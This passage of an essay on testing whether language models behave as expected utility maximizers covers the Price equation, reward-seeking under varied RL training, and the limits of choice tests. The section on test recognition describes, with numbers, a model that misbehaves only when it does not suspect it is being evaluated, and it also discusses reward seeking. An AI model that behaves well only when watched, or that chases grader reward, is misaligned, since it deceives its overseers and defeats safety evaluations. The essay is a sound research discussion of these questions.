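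Other researchers study why such a tendency would spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward $w$, the average level of a trait $z$ changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}.$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and long answers get an average reward of 0.6 while short ones get 0.4. The covariance between length and reward is 0.05. Dividing it by the average reward of 0.5 gives 0.1, so the share of long answers rises from 50% to 60% in one round, even if length itself isn't graded. A trait can spread only if some answers already have it. A simulation with a simple artificial policy confirmed that traits correlated with reward became more common without being rewarded themselves.

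*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, suppose a specialized trick adds 5 points in one environment and nothing elsewhere, while working out what the grader rewards adds 1 point everywhere. The trick is better if the developer trains only in that environment. Across ten environments, the trick adds half a point on average, so seeking reward is better.

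A model can seek reward without having one utility function over outcomes in the world. It will prefer compact code under one grader and long code under another, so utilities fitted to its coding choices will change with the grader. A single function could still describe the model if its utility depended on the score. But the model would also have to treat scores consistently across tasks, compare a point today with a point tomorrow, and value a 50% chance of 100 points, and otherwise 0, at the average of the utilities of 0 and 100. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't measure any of this, or show what the model would want in ordinary use, where there may be no grader. A model that sides with the grader more often than before may also have other aims that sometimes determine its choices instead.

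### What a test leaves out

A question with two options is a very small world. The experimenter lists both consequences in a line of text, and the model's answer has no effect beyond the conversation. An agent with access to a company's email has to find its own options, and nobody has described their consequences to it. To apply the test results to that agent, researchers would have to know that the test is, in Savage's terms, a microcosm of the agent's work, and they can't verify that. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the fitted utilities were useless even in a slightly larger world, with a text to write and a prize to win.

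Models can also recognize a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, it will misbehave in 2% of them and have a 13% chance of completing 100 tests without misbehaving. In ordinary use, if it suspects a test 10% of the time, it will misbehave 45% of the time.

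Wang and colleagues think suspicion matters less for their experiments, because their models had to do the tasks they chose and most of the choices had no obviously right answer. That is reasonable for a choice between sorting words and inventing metaphors, but less so for questions about shutdown or power, where a model can easily guess which answer its developers want. A model that recognizes a test of consistency might also try to look consistent. Implanting beliefs through training, as Højmark and colleagues did, avoids some of these problems because the prompt can look ordinary.

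### What would settle the question

Since any behaviour maximizes some utility function over whole histories, researchers have to decide in advance what the function may depend on. For example, they could allow it to depend on money, lives saved and hours of work, but not on the order in which the options are presented. Results could then count for or against treating a system as an expected utility maximizer.

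| What researchers vary | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| A prize that two lotteries share | The choice stays the same | The choice reverses |
| Wording and order, with the same consequences | The same utilities predict the answers | Firm preferences reverse |
| Repeated answers to many questions | One ranking predicts new choices as well as several do | Several rankings predict them better |
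| The outcome of doing good work | The model does better work for outcomes it ranks higher | Its work stays the same, though it could do better |
| Questions, bets and decisions about one event | One credence explains them all | Each needs a different credence |
| Tests and ordinary use | Utilities from tests predict what the agent does at work | They predict little outside tests |

No real system will act exactly like an expected utility maximizer, so measuring how closely it does is more useful than a pass/fail test. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner 2026) proposes such a measure and applies it to language models. A fair test also compares expected utility maximization with other hypotheses, such as that the model imitates a helpful assistant or follows a few fixed rules. If one of these predicts the same choices with fewer assumptions, a good fit to expected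 utility is weak evidence that the model maximizes it.

So far, the most capable models do well on repeated questions and on acting in line with a single credence. The evidence on lotteries is encouraging but comes from old models, and the evidence on effort is negative. The last row of the table matters most for safety and has the least evidence. Researchers could start to fill it by fitting utilities to an agent's test choices, publishing predictions about its next thousand real tasks, and checking those predictions against the logs. The most informative tasks would be those where the utilities predict that the agent will break a rule.
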